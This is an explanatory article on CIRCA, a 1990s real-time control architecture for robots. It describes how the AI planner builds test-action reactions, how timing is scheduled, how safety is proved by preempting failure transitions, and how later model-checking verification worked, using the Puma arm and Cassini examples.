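# CIRCA: David Musliner's architecture for real-time AI control with safety guarantees

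## What problem does CIRCA solve, and how is it built?

The Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture (CIRCA) is a software design for controlling robots and other autonomous machines when a late response could be disastrous. It divides the work between two subsystems that run in parallel. One plans, using whatever AI methods suit the problem, and takes as long as it needs. The other repeats a set of simple reactions whose timing CIRCA has checked in advance. David Musliner developed CIRCA at the University of Michigan in the early 1990s with Edmund Durfee, who worked on planning and distributed AI, and Kang Shin, a specialist in real-time computing.

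Musliner's 1993 doctoral thesis, *CIRCA*, which Durfee and Shin supervised, gives a book-length account of the design. The three also presented the architecture that year in an IEEE journal article, also titled *CIRCA* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1993). *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out in full the theory behind CIRCA's guarantees. By then Musliner had moved to the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis, where the work continued, as *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) describes. He was later connected with the company Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), under whose name Patent Leaderboard's *David Musliner* lists three patents issued from 2018 to 2022.

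### Why planning and deadlines conflict

Engineers call a task hard real-time when a missed deadline counts as catastrophic failure. The usual examples are aircraft control, medical monitoring and nuclear plant control. Engineers must know beforehand that a system for such a task will be fast enough for its surroundings, so speed alone does not make a system real-time in this sense. Musliner observes that people may call a database "real-time" if it answers within a few seconds, but it would be useless in an application that needs answers in milliseconds, and nobody had established which deadlines it could meet.

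Real-time engineers get that knowledge from worst-case execution times. They determine the longest each task can take to run, then build a schedule in which every task meets its deadline even if they all take that long. This method requires a complete list of the tasks, with their worst-case execution times and deadlines, before any task starts.

A planner fits badly into such a timetable. It searches through possible courses of action for one that leads to a goal. In general this problem is intractable, and the worst case can take several orders of magnitude longer than the average one. If a plan usually takes one second to find but might take a thousand, the engineer has to reserve a thousand seconds, and the processor stands idle nearly all the time. In the 1995 paper, Musliner and colleagues point out that a program that learns, or that has a very expressive way of representing knowledge,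 may have no upper bound on its running time, so no reservation would be large enough.

One option is to interrupt the planner when time runs out. Computer scientists had already developed "any-time" algorithms, which keep improving an answer and can return the best one so far whenever they are interrupted. Musliner argues that a real-time AI system has to "do the right thing, by the right time", and that an any-time algorithm guarantees only the timing. A program can stop at the deadline or when its answer is good enough, whichever comes first, but it can't guarantee a good enough answer by the deadline unless someone knows how long that answer takes to compute.

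Musliner illustrates how hard that is with Newton's method, a standard routine for finding where a function equals zero. To reach a precision of 0.01 on x², the routine needs 7 steps from a starting guess of 1 and 11 steps from a guess of 20. The same two guesses take 27 and 502 steps on e^(25x) − 1. A particular algorithm might still have a reliable conversion from time to quality on a narrow class of problems, but a general planner is probably no more predictable than these few lines of numerical code.

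Another school of robotics had largely given up planning. Its "reactive" systems map sensor readings to actions with little or no lookahead, so their response times are short and have a known limit. But that limit helps only if it is right for the environment, which the builders of these systems had not proved. Musliner and colleagues describe two ways of getting the rate wrong. A system can be under-reactive, acting on stale information, or over-reactive, committing to a poor action when there was time to compute a better one. By then some researchers were generating reactive controllers automatically from a description of the goals and the environment. Those controllers chose the correct action for each situation within the model, but they too lacked a proof about timing.

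CIRCA is based on a distinction between being "intelligent in real-time" and being "intelligent about real-time". A system that is intelligent in real-time has to run its AI methods under deadlines. One that is intelligent about real-time, like CIRCA, uses them to reason about the tasks that have deadlines, and this reasoning can take any amount of time. Human engineers have always worked this way, taking far longer to design a braking system than the brakes have to respond. *Automating the Design of Real-Time Reactive Systems* (Musliner, Shin and Durfee, 1994) presents CIRCA as an automated designer that plans reactions, derives their timing requirements, and then schedules and runs them. Unlike most human designers, it also has to produce the next version of the controller while the machine is running on the current one.

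### The Puma task and its test-action pairs

In most of the published examples, a simulated Puma, an industrial robot arm, packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The parts come in several shapes, such as squares, rectangles and triangles. Each shape needs its own packing strategy, and the control system may not have all of these strategies at the start. Parts arrive with a known maximum frequency. Each part lies at the end of the belt until the next one pushes it off, unless the arm picks it up first. An emergency light may also come on at any moment, and the arm then has a limited time to press a button beside it. The system fails if a part falls on the floor or the arm doesn't press the button in time. The task therefore combines two hard deadlines with a search problem, the packing, which takes an unpredictable amount of time.

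CIRCA has three components. The AI subsystem (AIS) uses its model of the world to derive the reactions that the arm will need. It passes these to the Scheduler, which tries to fit them into a repeating timetable. The real-time subsystem (RTS) then does nothing but execute the timetable repeatedly.

Each reaction takes the form of a test-action pair (TAP), a rule that checks a condition and acts if the condition holds. CIRCA generated the following one for the Puma, to put a rectangular part into the box:

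| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Test | the part is in the gripper and is rectangular |
| Action | place the rectangle in the box |
| Resources | overhead camera, arm |
| Longest time to test | 0.2 seconds |
| Longest time to act | 2.5 seconds |
| Maximum period | 11.2 seconds |

The two worst-case times, for the camera check and the arm movement, add up to 2.7 seconds. These times depend on the equipment, while the maximum period comes from the planner's reasoning about the world. If the RTS runs this pair at least once every 11.2 seconds, the arm will have dealt with the current part by the time the next one arrives. This one reaction can therefore take up 2.7 of every 11.2 seconds, or about a quarter of the RTS's time, and the Scheduler has to fit all the other reactions into the rest.

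An earlier prototype, with simpler TAPs, steered a Hero 2000 mobile robot through the hallways of a university building. In *Reasoning about Bounded Reactivity to Achieve Real-Time Guarantees*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin describe a TAP that stops the robot when the sonar finds an object too close ahead. Its test takes at most 0.1 seconds and its action at most 0.03 seconds, and it must run at least every 1.5 seconds. This maximum period depends on the robot's speed, so a slower robot could check less often.

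The AIS proposes a set of TAPs with their maximum periods. The Scheduler tries to fit them into a timetable, given their worst-case times and the available sensors, actuators and processor time, and returns either a workable timetable or a report of failure. After a failure, the AIS may change a period, choose a different TAP for the same purpose or leave a reaction out. After a success, the AIS sends the timetable to the RTS as a control plan. All three components can work at once, with the RTS running one plan while the AIS and the Scheduler prepare the next.

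### Which reactions get a guarantee

CIRCA has two classes of goals. It must meet control-level goals by a deadline to avoid failure, and it tries to guarantee that it will. For the Puma, these are keeping parts from falling off the belt (they may be fragile or explosive) and pressing the button when the light comes on. CIRCA pursues task-level goals, such as packing parts in the box, when it can. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part to the box, the arm may put the part down on a nearby table and go to the button.

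A task-level goal can also have a deadline, as long as the deadline is negotiable. A mobile robot that is late for a meeting with another robot can arrange a new time, but it can't postpone avoiding a wall. The designer supplies the priorities, which in the prototype were only "critical" and "not critical", and CIRCA uses its model to work out which actions need a guarantee. These can include actions that serve task-level goals. The TAP above, which puts a rectangle in the box, has a guaranteed period because the arm must finish with one part in time for the next.

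Reactions without a guarantee run in spare time, which is usually available because the timetable allows for the worst case. Suppose the RTS reaches the rectangle TAP and the gripper is empty. The test fails within 0.2 seconds, which frees the 2.5 seconds set aside for the action. The RTS can use that time to run a TAP from a separate list of what Musliner calls "if-time" TAPs. How often these run depends on how busy the world is.

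The RTS could not keep to this timing if it had to wait for the AIS to finish a message, because the planner's running time is unpredictable. Musliner therefore put communication inside TAPs as well. Reading from the AIS is scheduled like any other reaction. At each turn, the RTS reads at most a fixed amount of data and continues immediately, whether or not anything has arrived. Sending works the same way.

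For the same reason, the RTS does not accept interrupts, which are signals that let a device break into a running program. Instead, it checks every important condition in its own loop, at a rate set by the AIS and the Scheduler. pSOS+, a commercial real-time operating system of the period, could respond to an interrupt in 6 microseconds, while the fastest possible TAP schedule took about 70. Musliner accepted the slower response because a stream of high-priority interrupts could delay less urgent reactions without limit.

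The prototype fell short of the design in places. It took in a new plan piece by piece but interpreted it all at once, which was easier to program. It also ran on Unix, an operating system that Musliner singles out as a source of unpredictable delay. CIRCA can guarantee predictable execution only on an operating system whose own functions have known time limits.

### What happens when an unknown part arrives

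*Integrating Intelligence and Real-Time Control into Manufacturing Systems*, by Musliner, Durfee and Shin, shows the two subsystems working together when a part reaches the end of the belt in a shape for which the system has no packing strategy. The control plan already contains a reaction that has the arm pick the part up and stack it on the table. This clears the belt by the deadline, although the part is not in the box.

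Meanwhile another TAP, which takes at most 0.0025 seconds to test and 0.04 seconds to act, detects the unknown shape and notifies the AIS. It is an if-time TAP, so CIRCA doesn't guarantee when it will send the message, but a late message only delays the packing. The AIS then searches for a way to pack the new shape. However long the search takes, the arm keeps stacking parts of that shape on the table and responding to the light.

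The world model in Musliner's thesis records whether there is a part on the table but deliberately doesn't count how many, which keeps the model small. A real table would eventually fill up, and the guarantee does not cover that case. The thesis also does not settle what the message to the AIS should contain. The planner needs the new shape itself, not just notice that there is one, but sending all the sensor data would be very inefficient. An automatic method for deciding when to send a message reported every situation from which the current plan could no longer reach all its goals. Once an unknown part was on the table, that included every situation, so Musliner preferred to report only the part's arrival.

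### How one plan hands over to the next

When the AIS has a packing method, it builds a new control plan that uses the method and sends the plan to the RTS, which reads it in small portions between its other tasks. Another TAP checks whether a complete plan has arrived. If so, the TAP ends the current loop, and the RTS swaps a few pointers in memory and starts the new timetable. The Puma's version of this TAP takes at most 0.0005 seconds to check for a plan and 0.005 seconds to switch to it.

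The state of the world when the RTS switches plans matters more than the speed of the switch. Each control plan keeps the machine safe over a limited range of situations (the next section explains the proof), and the RTS may change plans only in a situation that both plans cover. The Puma can usually switch at any time, because its new plan handles everything the old one did plus one more shape. A mobile robot needs more care. It might have separate plans for driving down a hallway to a door, going through the door and doing a job inside the room, and it would switch between them only while standing still.

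Musliner adds two conditions. First, no outside event may be able to move the world out of the shared situation, because the new plan could then take over in a situation it was not built for. Second, if the passage of time alone could return the world to the old plan's situations, the new plan must act before that happens.

CIRCA does not allow a hard deadline between consecutive plans, because that would impose a deadline on the planner, which the architecture is designed to avoid. If the second plan had to take over within ten seconds of some event during the first, the AIS would have to finish planning within those ten seconds. The AIS therefore has to divide a long task at points where the machine can wait indefinitely, or to which it can always return.

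Sometimes the AIS cannot tell in advance where the next handover should happen. It then gives the current plan a TAP that switches to any new plan as soon as one is complete. Once the AIS has worked out the next plan and the situation in which it should start, it first sends a copy of the current plan, identical except that it switches only in that situation. The RTS can adopt the copy at any moment because it covers everything the original covers. The AIS then sends the new plan, which stays in memory until the machine reaches that situation.

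## How does CIRCA prove that a plan is safe?

CIRCA's planner works out every situation the machine could get into, including failure, and chooses reactions fast enough to cut off every route to it. If no route is left, the plan is safe for as long as it runs. The proof is about the model of the world that Musliner and colleagues set out in 1995, so it holds only as far as that model is accurate.

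### States and transitions

The model is a graph in which each state describes all the features that matter at one moment. The model of the Puma robot arm has eleven features, such as whether the emergency light is on and whether the gripper holds a part. A single failure state represents every violation of a control-level goal, such as a part falling on the floor or an alarm going unanswered. Activities in progress are also features. While the arm moves towards the box, the world stays in one state, which includes that movement, and it changes state when the arm arrives.

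The world moves between states by transitions. Events are transitions that come from outside and can happen at any instant, like the light coming on. Actions are what the RTS does. Temporal transitions are changes that a continuing process may cause after some minimum time. They include missed deadlines, so if the light stays on for too long, a temporal transition leads to failure. Every transition has a minimum and a maximum delay, counted from when the world enters the state.

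| Transition | Minimum delay | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|
| Event | zero | unlimited |
| Temporal | above zero, depending on the process | unlimited |
| Action | shortest time to test and act | period plus worst-case execution time |

An unlimited maximum means the transition may never happen, so a plan can't rely on an event or a process to prevent a failure. The model therefore treats pushing the button as one indivisible action, although it takes the arm several seconds. If the model treated it as a process, it would have to allow for the possibility that the arm might never reach the button.

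The model contains no probabilities, because a guarantee has to cover everything possible, however unlikely. The planner also doesn't need to be given the order of outside events, because it considers every order.

### The longest delay before an action

An action is delayed longest when its test just misses a change. Suppose a TAP has period P and worst-case execution time C for its test and action together. The RTS starts the test, and an instant later the emergency light comes on. In the worst case, the test uses a snapshot from the moment it started, so this run misses the light. The next run may start as much as P later. It detects the light, but its action may not affect the world until the end of the run, after a further C. The longest possible delay is therefore P + C. The TAP that puts a rectangle in the box has a period of 11.2 seconds and a worst-case execution time of 2.7 seconds,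 so it could take 13.9 seconds to respond.

Now suppose that an unwanted temporal transition leads out of the same state, with minimum delay m. The action preempts it if

P + C < m

because the action then always comes first. The planner can choose only P, which must be less than m − C. No action can preempt an event, since an event may happen with no delay at all.

### From preemption to a proof

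Musliner and colleagues define a safe plan using three definitions. A set of states is event-closed if no event leads out of it. An event-closed set is "safe" if no event leads from it to failure either. The machine can still fail by waiting too long, so "safe" here means only that the controller always has some time to respond. No controller could guarantee safety if failure could follow an event instantly. A safely-controlled set is a safe set in which no temporal transition leads to failure or out of the set.

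A control plan has to turn a safe set into a safely-controlled one, and the planner proves that it does by deleting parts of the graph. Once the planner has chosen its actions, it can delete every transition that they preempt. If a state then has no transitions leading into it, and the world could not start there, the state can never occur, so the planner deletes it and every transition out of it. This may leave more states with no transitions leading into them, so the planner repeats the process until it can delete nothing more. It deletes only what cannot happen, so the remaining graph still contains everything that can. If no transition into the failure state remains, the machine cannot fail while the plan runs.

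The proof also holds for however long the plan runs. When the world is in a safely-controlled set, the next change must be an event, a temporal transition or an action. Events stay inside the set by definition, and the plan preempts any temporal transition that would leave it. The planner chose the actions and included the states they lead to in the set. The world is therefore still in the set after the change, and the same reasoning applies to every later change. This means the RTS can keep running the plan while the AIS spends an hour or a day on the next one.

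The model can safely include states that never occur in reality, although the planner wastes some effort on them. But if it omits a state that does occur, the plan may lack a reaction that the machine needs. The proof also assumes that whatever a test detects stays true until the action is finished, which the designer had to ensure in the prototype.

### The emergency light, with and without a part in the gripper

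In the 1995 paper, the Puma fails if the light stays on for 30 seconds, and pushing the button takes at most 3.5 seconds. If the arm is free when the light comes on, preemption requires P + 3.5 < 30, where P is the period of the button TAP in seconds. The TAP must therefore run at least once every 26.5 seconds, or slightly more often to allow for its test. If the period were 20 seconds, for example, the longest delay would be 23.5 seconds and the plan would be safe, but a period of 28 seconds would allow a delay of 31.5 seconds, which exceeds the 30-second limit.

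If the arm is carrying a part to the box, it has to stop and put the part on the table before it can push the button. The light is still on after each of these two actions, so failure is still possible, and less time remains to prevent it. Musliner and colleagues call this continued transition to failure a dependent temporal transition. Its minimum delay is the original minimum delay minus the longest time the earlier actions could have taken.

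Musliner's thesis gives worst-case times of 0.02 seconds to stop and 2 seconds to put the part down. The table below combines them with the paper's 30-second limit. The periods are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the time the tests take.

| Action | Longest time to act | Period (illustrative) | Longest delay | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the arm | 0.02 s | 4 s | 4.02 s | 25.98 s |
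| Put the part on the table | 2 s | 8 s | 10 s | 15.98 s |
| Push the button | 3.5 s | 12 s | 15.5 s | 0.48 s |

The plan is safe with about half a second to spare. A 20-second period for the button TAP was safe when the arm was free, but it would fail here because the response could take 23.5 seconds and only 15.98 seconds remain. The same TAP pushes the button in both situations, so it has to run as often as the harder situation requires.

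Adding up worst cases like this can be very pessimistic. Musliner gives the example of a timetable that contains only the three alarm reactions, which take 3 seconds each. Each reaction runs every 9 seconds, so its longest delay is 12 seconds. The best guarantee for the whole response is then 36 seconds, which would break the 30-second limit even though the work takes only 9 seconds. The total allows for every reaction just missing its turn, which can happen. For example, if the arm is still moving slightly when the RTS tests whether it can put the part down, that reaction has to wait another full cycle.

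He also tried merging several TAPs into one, which runs their tests in order and performs the first action that applies. This can shorten the response time, but the order of the tests matters. In one example, reaction A takes 5 units of time to test and 2 to act, while B takes 1 and 1. If A is tested first, the merged TAP has to run every 4 units to meet both deadlines, which is impossible because a single run can take 7. If B is tested first, a run can take 8 units, but the TAP only has to run every 8, so it can meet both deadlines. Musliner had working code for merged TAPs but no reliable way to decide which TAPs to merge.

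Dependent transitions also make one kind of plan unacceptable. Suppose the light is on and the plan stops the arm, then immediately starts it moving again. The world is back in the state it came from, with nothing gained, and the planner would count the full 30 seconds from there although some of them have gone. Musliner and colleagues call this an action loop: a cycle of states joined only by actions. CIRCA cannot tell how many times the machine has been round such a loop, so the planner rejects any plan that contains one. It allows cycles that include an event or a temporal transition, since the world may keep undoing what the machine has done. (The later versions of CIRCA use model checking to keep track of time along each path.)

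### The five phases of planning

CIRCA's planner builds the graph and chooses the actions together, in the first of five phases. Drawing the whole graph first and then deleting from it would be wasteful, because a single well-chosen action can make large parts of the graph unreachable.

The planner starts from the possible initial states and keeps a stack of states still to examine. For each one, it adds the states that events and temporal transitions could lead to, then chooses an action. If the state could lead to failure, only actions fast enough to preempt the failure are acceptable. Otherwise the planner may also choose to do nothing. It picks among the acceptable actions by looking a few transitions ahead (four were enough for the Puma) and scoring the resulting states. It scores violating one control-level goal as worse than missing every task-level goal. If no acceptable action remains,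 or the choice creates an action loop, the planner goes back to an earlier choice and tries an alternative. The phase ends when the stack is empty and failure is unreachable.

The planner then checks the task-level goals by a much weaker standard: each goal must hold in at least one reachable state. For the Puma, this shows that the arm may pack a part, but not that it ever will. If the plan fails this check, the planner stores it and looks for a better one. The AIS can interrupt the search and use the best safe plan found so far.

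The second phase shortens the tests. In one version of the Puma task, the planner had chosen to push the button in 54 states, each with eleven features. Checking for all of them would be slow, so CIRCA uses ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples, to find a short test that separates these 54 states from the other reachable ones. In this case, it was enough to check that the light is on and there is no part in the gripper. Many states where the planner never chose this action would also pass the test, but none of them is reachable. The test doesn't even check that the arm is not busy, which the action requires. It is therefore correct only because the plan keeps the world within the reachable states.

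Next, CIRCA chooses sensors for the tests. The overhead camera, for example, takes up to 0.1 seconds to report the position of the arm or the type of part. The prototype chose sensors with a lookup table instead of a search. The table also lets the meaning of a feature change as CIRCA learns. "Known part type" means a square until the AIS finds a way to pack rectangles, and then it means a square or a rectangle.

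CIRCA now knows how long each complete TAP takes, so it can assign periods in the fourth phase and build a timetable in the fifth. The deletions in the first phase depended on reactions that the planner expected to be fast enough. If the chosen sensors are too slow, or the Scheduler can't fit the reactions together, those deletions are no longer justified and the planner has to make different choices. A plan is guaranteed to be safe only when all five phases have succeeded.

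### Dividing the time among the reactions

A TAP that deals with a danger on its own has a period just under m − C. The reactions in a chain, like the three that respond to the alarm, share one time limit. Their periods must add up to less than the slack, which is the limit minus the sum of their worst-case execution times. The slack can be divided among them in many ways.

Musliner and colleagues first divided the slack in proportion to execution time, so that long reactions would run less often and every reaction would take up the same share of the RTS's time. This fails in their own example, where two reactions take 10 and 100 milliseconds and the limit is 500 milliseconds. The slack is 500 − 110 = 390 milliseconds, and the short reaction receives 10/110 of that, which gives it a period of 35 milliseconds. But the RTS never interrupts a TAP, so the short reaction has to wait 100 milliseconds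 whenever the long one runs, and no timetable could run it every 35.

The corrected rule first gives every reaction a period as long as the longest execution time, then divides only the remainder in proportion to execution time. Here each reaction receives 100 milliseconds, which leaves 190 to divide. The short reaction's period becomes 117 milliseconds and the long one's 272. Alternating between them takes 110 milliseconds per round, which satisfies both periods. With more than two reactions, short ones could still have periods that left too little room for the rest. For the Puma, starting each reaction at 1.2 times the longest execution time worked best, though Musliner and colleagues had tried it on only a few scheduling problems.

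The Scheduler builds the timetable by simulating the RTS. At each step it runs the reaction whose deadline is closest, then searches the simulation record for a stretch that can repeat indefinitely. Always choosing the closest deadline can produce needlessly long timetables. In Musliner's example, reaction A takes 4 seconds and must run every 10 seconds, and B takes 5 seconds and must run every 50. The Scheduler would run A eleven times before running B once. Musliner therefore let it run another reaction when there is enough time before the most urgent one must start, which reduces the timetable to B followed by A. Most Puma timetables contained between 15 and 35 runs of TAPs, and the Scheduler found them in well under a minute.

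The 1995 paper nevertheless calls the Scheduler the weak link, because its algorithm is so simple. It ignores dependencies between reactions, such as one having to come before another, and a better scheduler could guarantee more reactions. This makes CIRCA reject plans that might have worked, but it doesn't make an accepted plan unsafe.

When no timetable fits, CIRCA can also use a less precise action or stop treating some outcomes as failures. In their 1994 paper, Musliner and colleagues gave the Puma two ways to put a part in the box, a precise movement that takes 4 seconds and a rougher one that takes 2.5. The rougher movement let CIRCA guarantee a response to more frequent parts and alarms, but it needs an inch of clearance around each part. With it, the arm packed an average of 26 parts before one didn't fit, compared with 45 for the precise movement. In another experiment, CIRCA stopped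 treating a dropped part as a failure. It could then guarantee its response to more frequent alarms, but the arm dropped more parts as parts and alarms came more often.

### How many states the planner has to examine

One version of the Puma task has 5,120 combinations of feature values. The planner examined 330 states to build a complete plan, and under the final plan the world can reach only 158 of them. So CIRCA can prove a plan safe without listing every conceivable state. Comparing 330 with 5,120 somewhat overstates how much work the planner avoids, because the larger number includes combinations that could never occur, such as a part in the gripper while the gripper is free. Some of the reduction comes from the structure of the world, and the three counts don't show how much comes from choosing actions early.

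They are also weak evidence about larger problems. In the version with 330 states, the parts had only one shape. When Musliner added a second, the number of states rose to 1,294. The model recorded the shape of the part on the belt, in the gripper and on the table separately, so the planner had to consider every combination. Musliner describes this growth as exponential, but his own estimate rises with the cube of the number of possible values (each shape, plus "no part"), because there are three such features. The growth is exponential in the number of features, since each new one at least doubles the possible combinations.

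Musliner's remedy was to describe the parts less precisely. If the model distinguishes only between shapes the system can pack and shapes it can't, the planner examines 826 states no matter how many shapes there are. The designer has to find such a simplification for each new task.

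## How does model checking verify a controller as it is built?

CIRCA's first planner tracked time by subtracting worst-case delays as it moved from one state to the next. By 1999 Musliner and his Honeywell colleagues Robert Goldman and Michael Pelican had replaced this method with a model checker, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a model for a violation of a stated property. In CIRCA, the property is that the machine never reaches failure. Later papers call a control plan a controller, and they call the part of the AI subsystem that builds it the Controller Synthesis Module (CSM). The CSM runs the model checker each time it adds a reaction.

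### A bomb with its timer already running

An action preempts an unwanted transition if it always happens before the transition. In *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers* (2001), Goldman, Musliner and Pelican use the example of a bomb to explain why one state isn't enough to judge this. Someone who wants to throw a bomb out of the window needs to know both how long the throw takes and how long the timer has been running.

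Suppose the bomb explodes 10 seconds after its timer starts, and the throw takes 3 seconds. A robot that finds the bomb just as the timer starts has plenty of time. If it has already spent 8 seconds putting down a box, it has only 2 seconds left and the throw is too slow. The planner's description of the world is the same in both cases, with a live bomb in the room and the robot's gripper free, even though the robot reached that state by different paths.

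The CSM plans with states that ignore elapsed time, and the verifier tracks the clocks, because adding time to the states could cause two problems. It could multiply the number of states by kⁿ for n processes lasting up to k time units each, as Goldman, Pelican and Musliner (2004) calculate in *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces*. Five processes of up to 100 units would multiply the number by ten billion. The resulting controller might also be impossible to run, because the RTS has no clock and could not distinguish two states that differ only in time.

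### The controller and its environment as timed automata

A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. The clocks all run at the same speed, and a transition can reset any of them to zero. Conditions on the clocks limit when the automaton may take a transition and when it must leave a state. The clocks can take infinitely many values, but an algorithm can always decide whether the automaton can reach a given state. Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata, proved this, according to an article by Srivathsan. Verifiers check reachability by handling whole ranges of clock values at once.

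Goldman, Musliner and Pelican describe CIRCA's model in a paper for the workshop proceedings *Planning via Model Checking*, edited by Kabanza and Thiébaux (2002). It combines three kinds of automaton:

- One automaton follows the state of the world. It has no clocks, and one of its states is failure.
- Each event or process outside CIRCA's control has an automaton with its own clock. The clock starts when the transition becomes possible and keeps running for as long as it stays possible, even if the world changes state in the meantime.
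- One automaton represents the RTS, with a clock for the action it is about to take.

In the bomb example, the timer's clock starts when the timer does and is still running after the robot puts down the box, so the verifier finds that the throw comes too late.

The verifier checks for two kinds of mistake. One is a transition that the CSM planned to preempt but that can still happen. This counts as a failure even if the transition is harmless, because the rest of the controller depends on it being preempted. The other is a race, in which the RTS tests the world and commits to an action, but the world changes before the action takes effect. The original proof assumed that races could not happen. The 2002 model includes them, although Goldman and his colleagues had not finished implementing the check.

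### Choosing an action, then checking it

The CSM works outwards from the initial states, as the original planner did, but it now runs the verifier after each choice. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose a reachable state that has no decision yet.
2. Decide which of the uncontrolled transitions from that state to preempt. Any that lead to failure must be among them.
3. Choose an action for the state, or choose to do nothing.
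4. Run the verifier on the controller so far.
5. If it is unsafe, go back and change a decision. If it is safe, work out which states are now reachable and continue until they all have decisions.

Goldman and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. From the initial state, the CSM chooses an action that leads to a goal state, but a temporal transition may take the world to a second state instead. The goal state is safe, so the CSM chooses to do nothing there. In the second state, it tries an action that leads to a third state, but the verifier finds that failure could happen before the world gets there. The CSM replaces that action with a faster one that leads to the goal. The controller is now complete, because only the rejected action led to the third state, so that state needs no decision.

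Most of these checks take place before the controller is complete. The verifier treats every state without a decision as a "safe haven", so a path that enters one ends there and counts as successful. An incomplete controller may therefore pass even though the CSM will later find no safe action for one of those states. If a controller fails the check, adding decisions for more states cannot fix it, because every state on the path to failure already has a decision. The CSM has to change one of those decisions.

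By the last check, every reachable state has a decision, so no havens remain and the verifier follows every path in full. Skipping all the earlier checks would not weaken the guarantee, but they catch bad decisions before the CSM builds on them.

In *Synthesis-Specific Verification* (2001), Musliner and Goldman call the resulting controllers "correct by construction", provided that the model, planner and verifier are all correct. The Scheduler must still find a workable timetable.

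### Cassini's backup unit

One of the group's test problems comes from the Cassini spacecraft, which had to fire its main engine to enter orbit around Saturn. The spacecraft relied on an inertial reference unit to stay on course during the burn, and it had a second one as a backup. The model includes these transitions, with delays in unspecified time units:

| Transition | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|
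| Start warming unit 1 | the unit is warming | at most 1 |
| Unit 1 warms up | the unit is on | 45 to 90 |
| Unit 1 breaks | the unit is broken | any time while it is on |
| The engine burns while the active unit is broken | failure | at least 5 |

Warming up is a kind of transition that the original CIRCA lacked. Goldman, Pelican and Musliner call it a reliable temporal transition in *Hard Real-time Mode Logic Synthesis for Hybrid Control* (1999). Unlike an ordinary temporal transition, it has a maximum delay, so the CSM can assume the unit is warm after 90 time units.

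Failure occurs only when the engine is on, unit 1 is the active unit, and unit 1 is broken. The break is an event, so no action can preempt it. Once it happens, the controller has less than 5 time units to change one of the other two conditions. If the backup is cold and warms at the same rate as unit 1, warming it will take at least 45 time units. The controller therefore has to warm the backup in advance, so that it only has to switch units when unit 1 breaks.

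One TAP in the published controller selects unit 2 if unit 1 is broken and either of two conditions holds: no unit is active and unit 2 is on, or unit 1 is active and the engine is on. In the second case, the TAP doesn't check that unit 2 is warm, presumably because the plan never allows a burn without a warm backup.

Turning off the engine would also prevent this failure. The transitions that Goldman and his colleagues print are only examples, and they include turning the engine on but not off. On the real mission, stopping the engine was not acceptable. In NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Cassini Spacecraft at Saturn's Doorstep*, programme manager Robert Mitchell explains that the burn had to last all 96 minutes, and that engineers had programmed the spacecraft to continue even in an emergency.

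### Finding the decision to change

The CSM may not discover that it needs a warm backup until it reaches the state where unit 1 is broken, many decisions after it chose to start the engine. The simplest way to recover is chronological backtracking, which changes the most recent decision, then the one before it, and so on. This can waste a lot of time on decisions unrelated to the problem.

Goldman and colleagues give an example with four states. The CSM has chosen an action that leads from state 1 to state 2 and another that leads from state 2 to state 3. For state 3, it has chosen to do nothing. It has also allowed a temporal transition from state 1 to state 4, where no action is fast enough to prevent failure. Chronological backtracking would try every alternative for states 3 and 2, and everything that might follow from them, although none of these changes would affect state 4.

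When the verifier finds that failure is reachable, it returns a path to it, here from state 1 to state 4 to failure. The CSM translates each step of the path into the decisions that made it possible. These are the choice of action if the step is an action, or the decision not to preempt if it is an ordinary temporal transition. If the CSM did try to preempt the transition, it lists both the decision to preempt it and the action that was too slow.

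Once every action for state 4 has failed, the only other decision on the list is the one that allowed the transition from state 1. The CSM goes straight back to it, discards its choices for states 2 and 3, and tries to preempt the transition. This method, called backjumping, never examines more decisions than chronological backtracking, and Goldman and colleagues prove that it doesn't miss any safe controllers. If new decisions have made a safe controller unsafe, the path to failure must pass through a state that used to be a haven, so at least one of the new decisions is always on the list.

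They compared the two methods on 23 existing test problems, and report these three in detail:

| Problem | Chronological backtracking | Backjumping |
|---|---|---|
| Warming Cassini's backup | 143 backtracks, 1.5 seconds | 58 backjumps, 0.9 seconds |
| Robot arm | 235 backtracks, no answer after 20 minutes | 93 backjumps, 4.9 seconds |
| Simpler robot arm problem with no safe plan | 90 backtracks, about 0.5 seconds | 6 backjumps, 0.085 seconds |

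Backjumping greatly reduced running time on the medium and large problems and didn't measurably slow the others. Two more families of problems were designed to mislead the CSM's search. In one, a chain of up to eight actions leads to a goal that the machine can't safely pursue. As the chain grows, the running time rises exponentially with chronological backtracking but linearly with backjumping. The other requires actions in a particular order, and the search always tries the wrong order first. Backjumping helps less here because the most recent action contributes to each failure.

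### From Kronos to a verifier for CIRCA

At first the CSM used Kronos, a general-purpose verifier for timed automata. Kronos is built to check a finished design once, whereas the CSM checks a slightly different controller after every decision. Musliner and Goldman explain that this was inefficient because the CSM had to translate its whole model into Kronos's format for each check, then discard the translation. Kronos also had to represent every possible state, including the many that the controller made unreachable.

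The group therefore wrote its own verifier. It works directly from the CSM's descriptions of transitions and creates a state only when a path reaches it. In an early test, it took a total of 13.2 seconds on several problems, compared with 31.4 for the verifier it replaced. *HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues, 2018), the final report on a later project, describes the verifier as fully incremental, so it doesn't have to start again after each decision.

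The CSM can also reduce the number of states by leaving out details that don't matter, a technique called dynamic abstraction planning. The CSM starts with just two states, failure and everything else, and splits a state only when it needs more detail to find a safe action. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, a robot can push an emergency button only if its gripper is empty. The CSM splits the emergency state according to whether the gripper holds a part, but doesn't split the non-emergency state. Musliner's earlier remedy for large models relied on the designer to find such simplifications.

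The 2002 workshop paper compares three verifiers on 20 problems: a conventional verifier that the group had built into CIRCA, the new CIRCA-specific verifier, and Kronos. The times below are for building the whole controller with dynamic abstraction on a 440 MHz Sun workstation. The number of states is an upper limit for the final check.

| Problem | States | Kronos | Conventional verifier | CIRCA-specific verifier |
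|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma | 3,182,592 | over 20 minutes | over 20 minutes | 16.3 s |
| Puma without unknown parts | 448,512 | over 20 minutes | over 20 minutes | 5.7 s |
| Saturn orbit insertion, larger version | 129,024 | 77.0 s | 10.0 s | 1.2 s |
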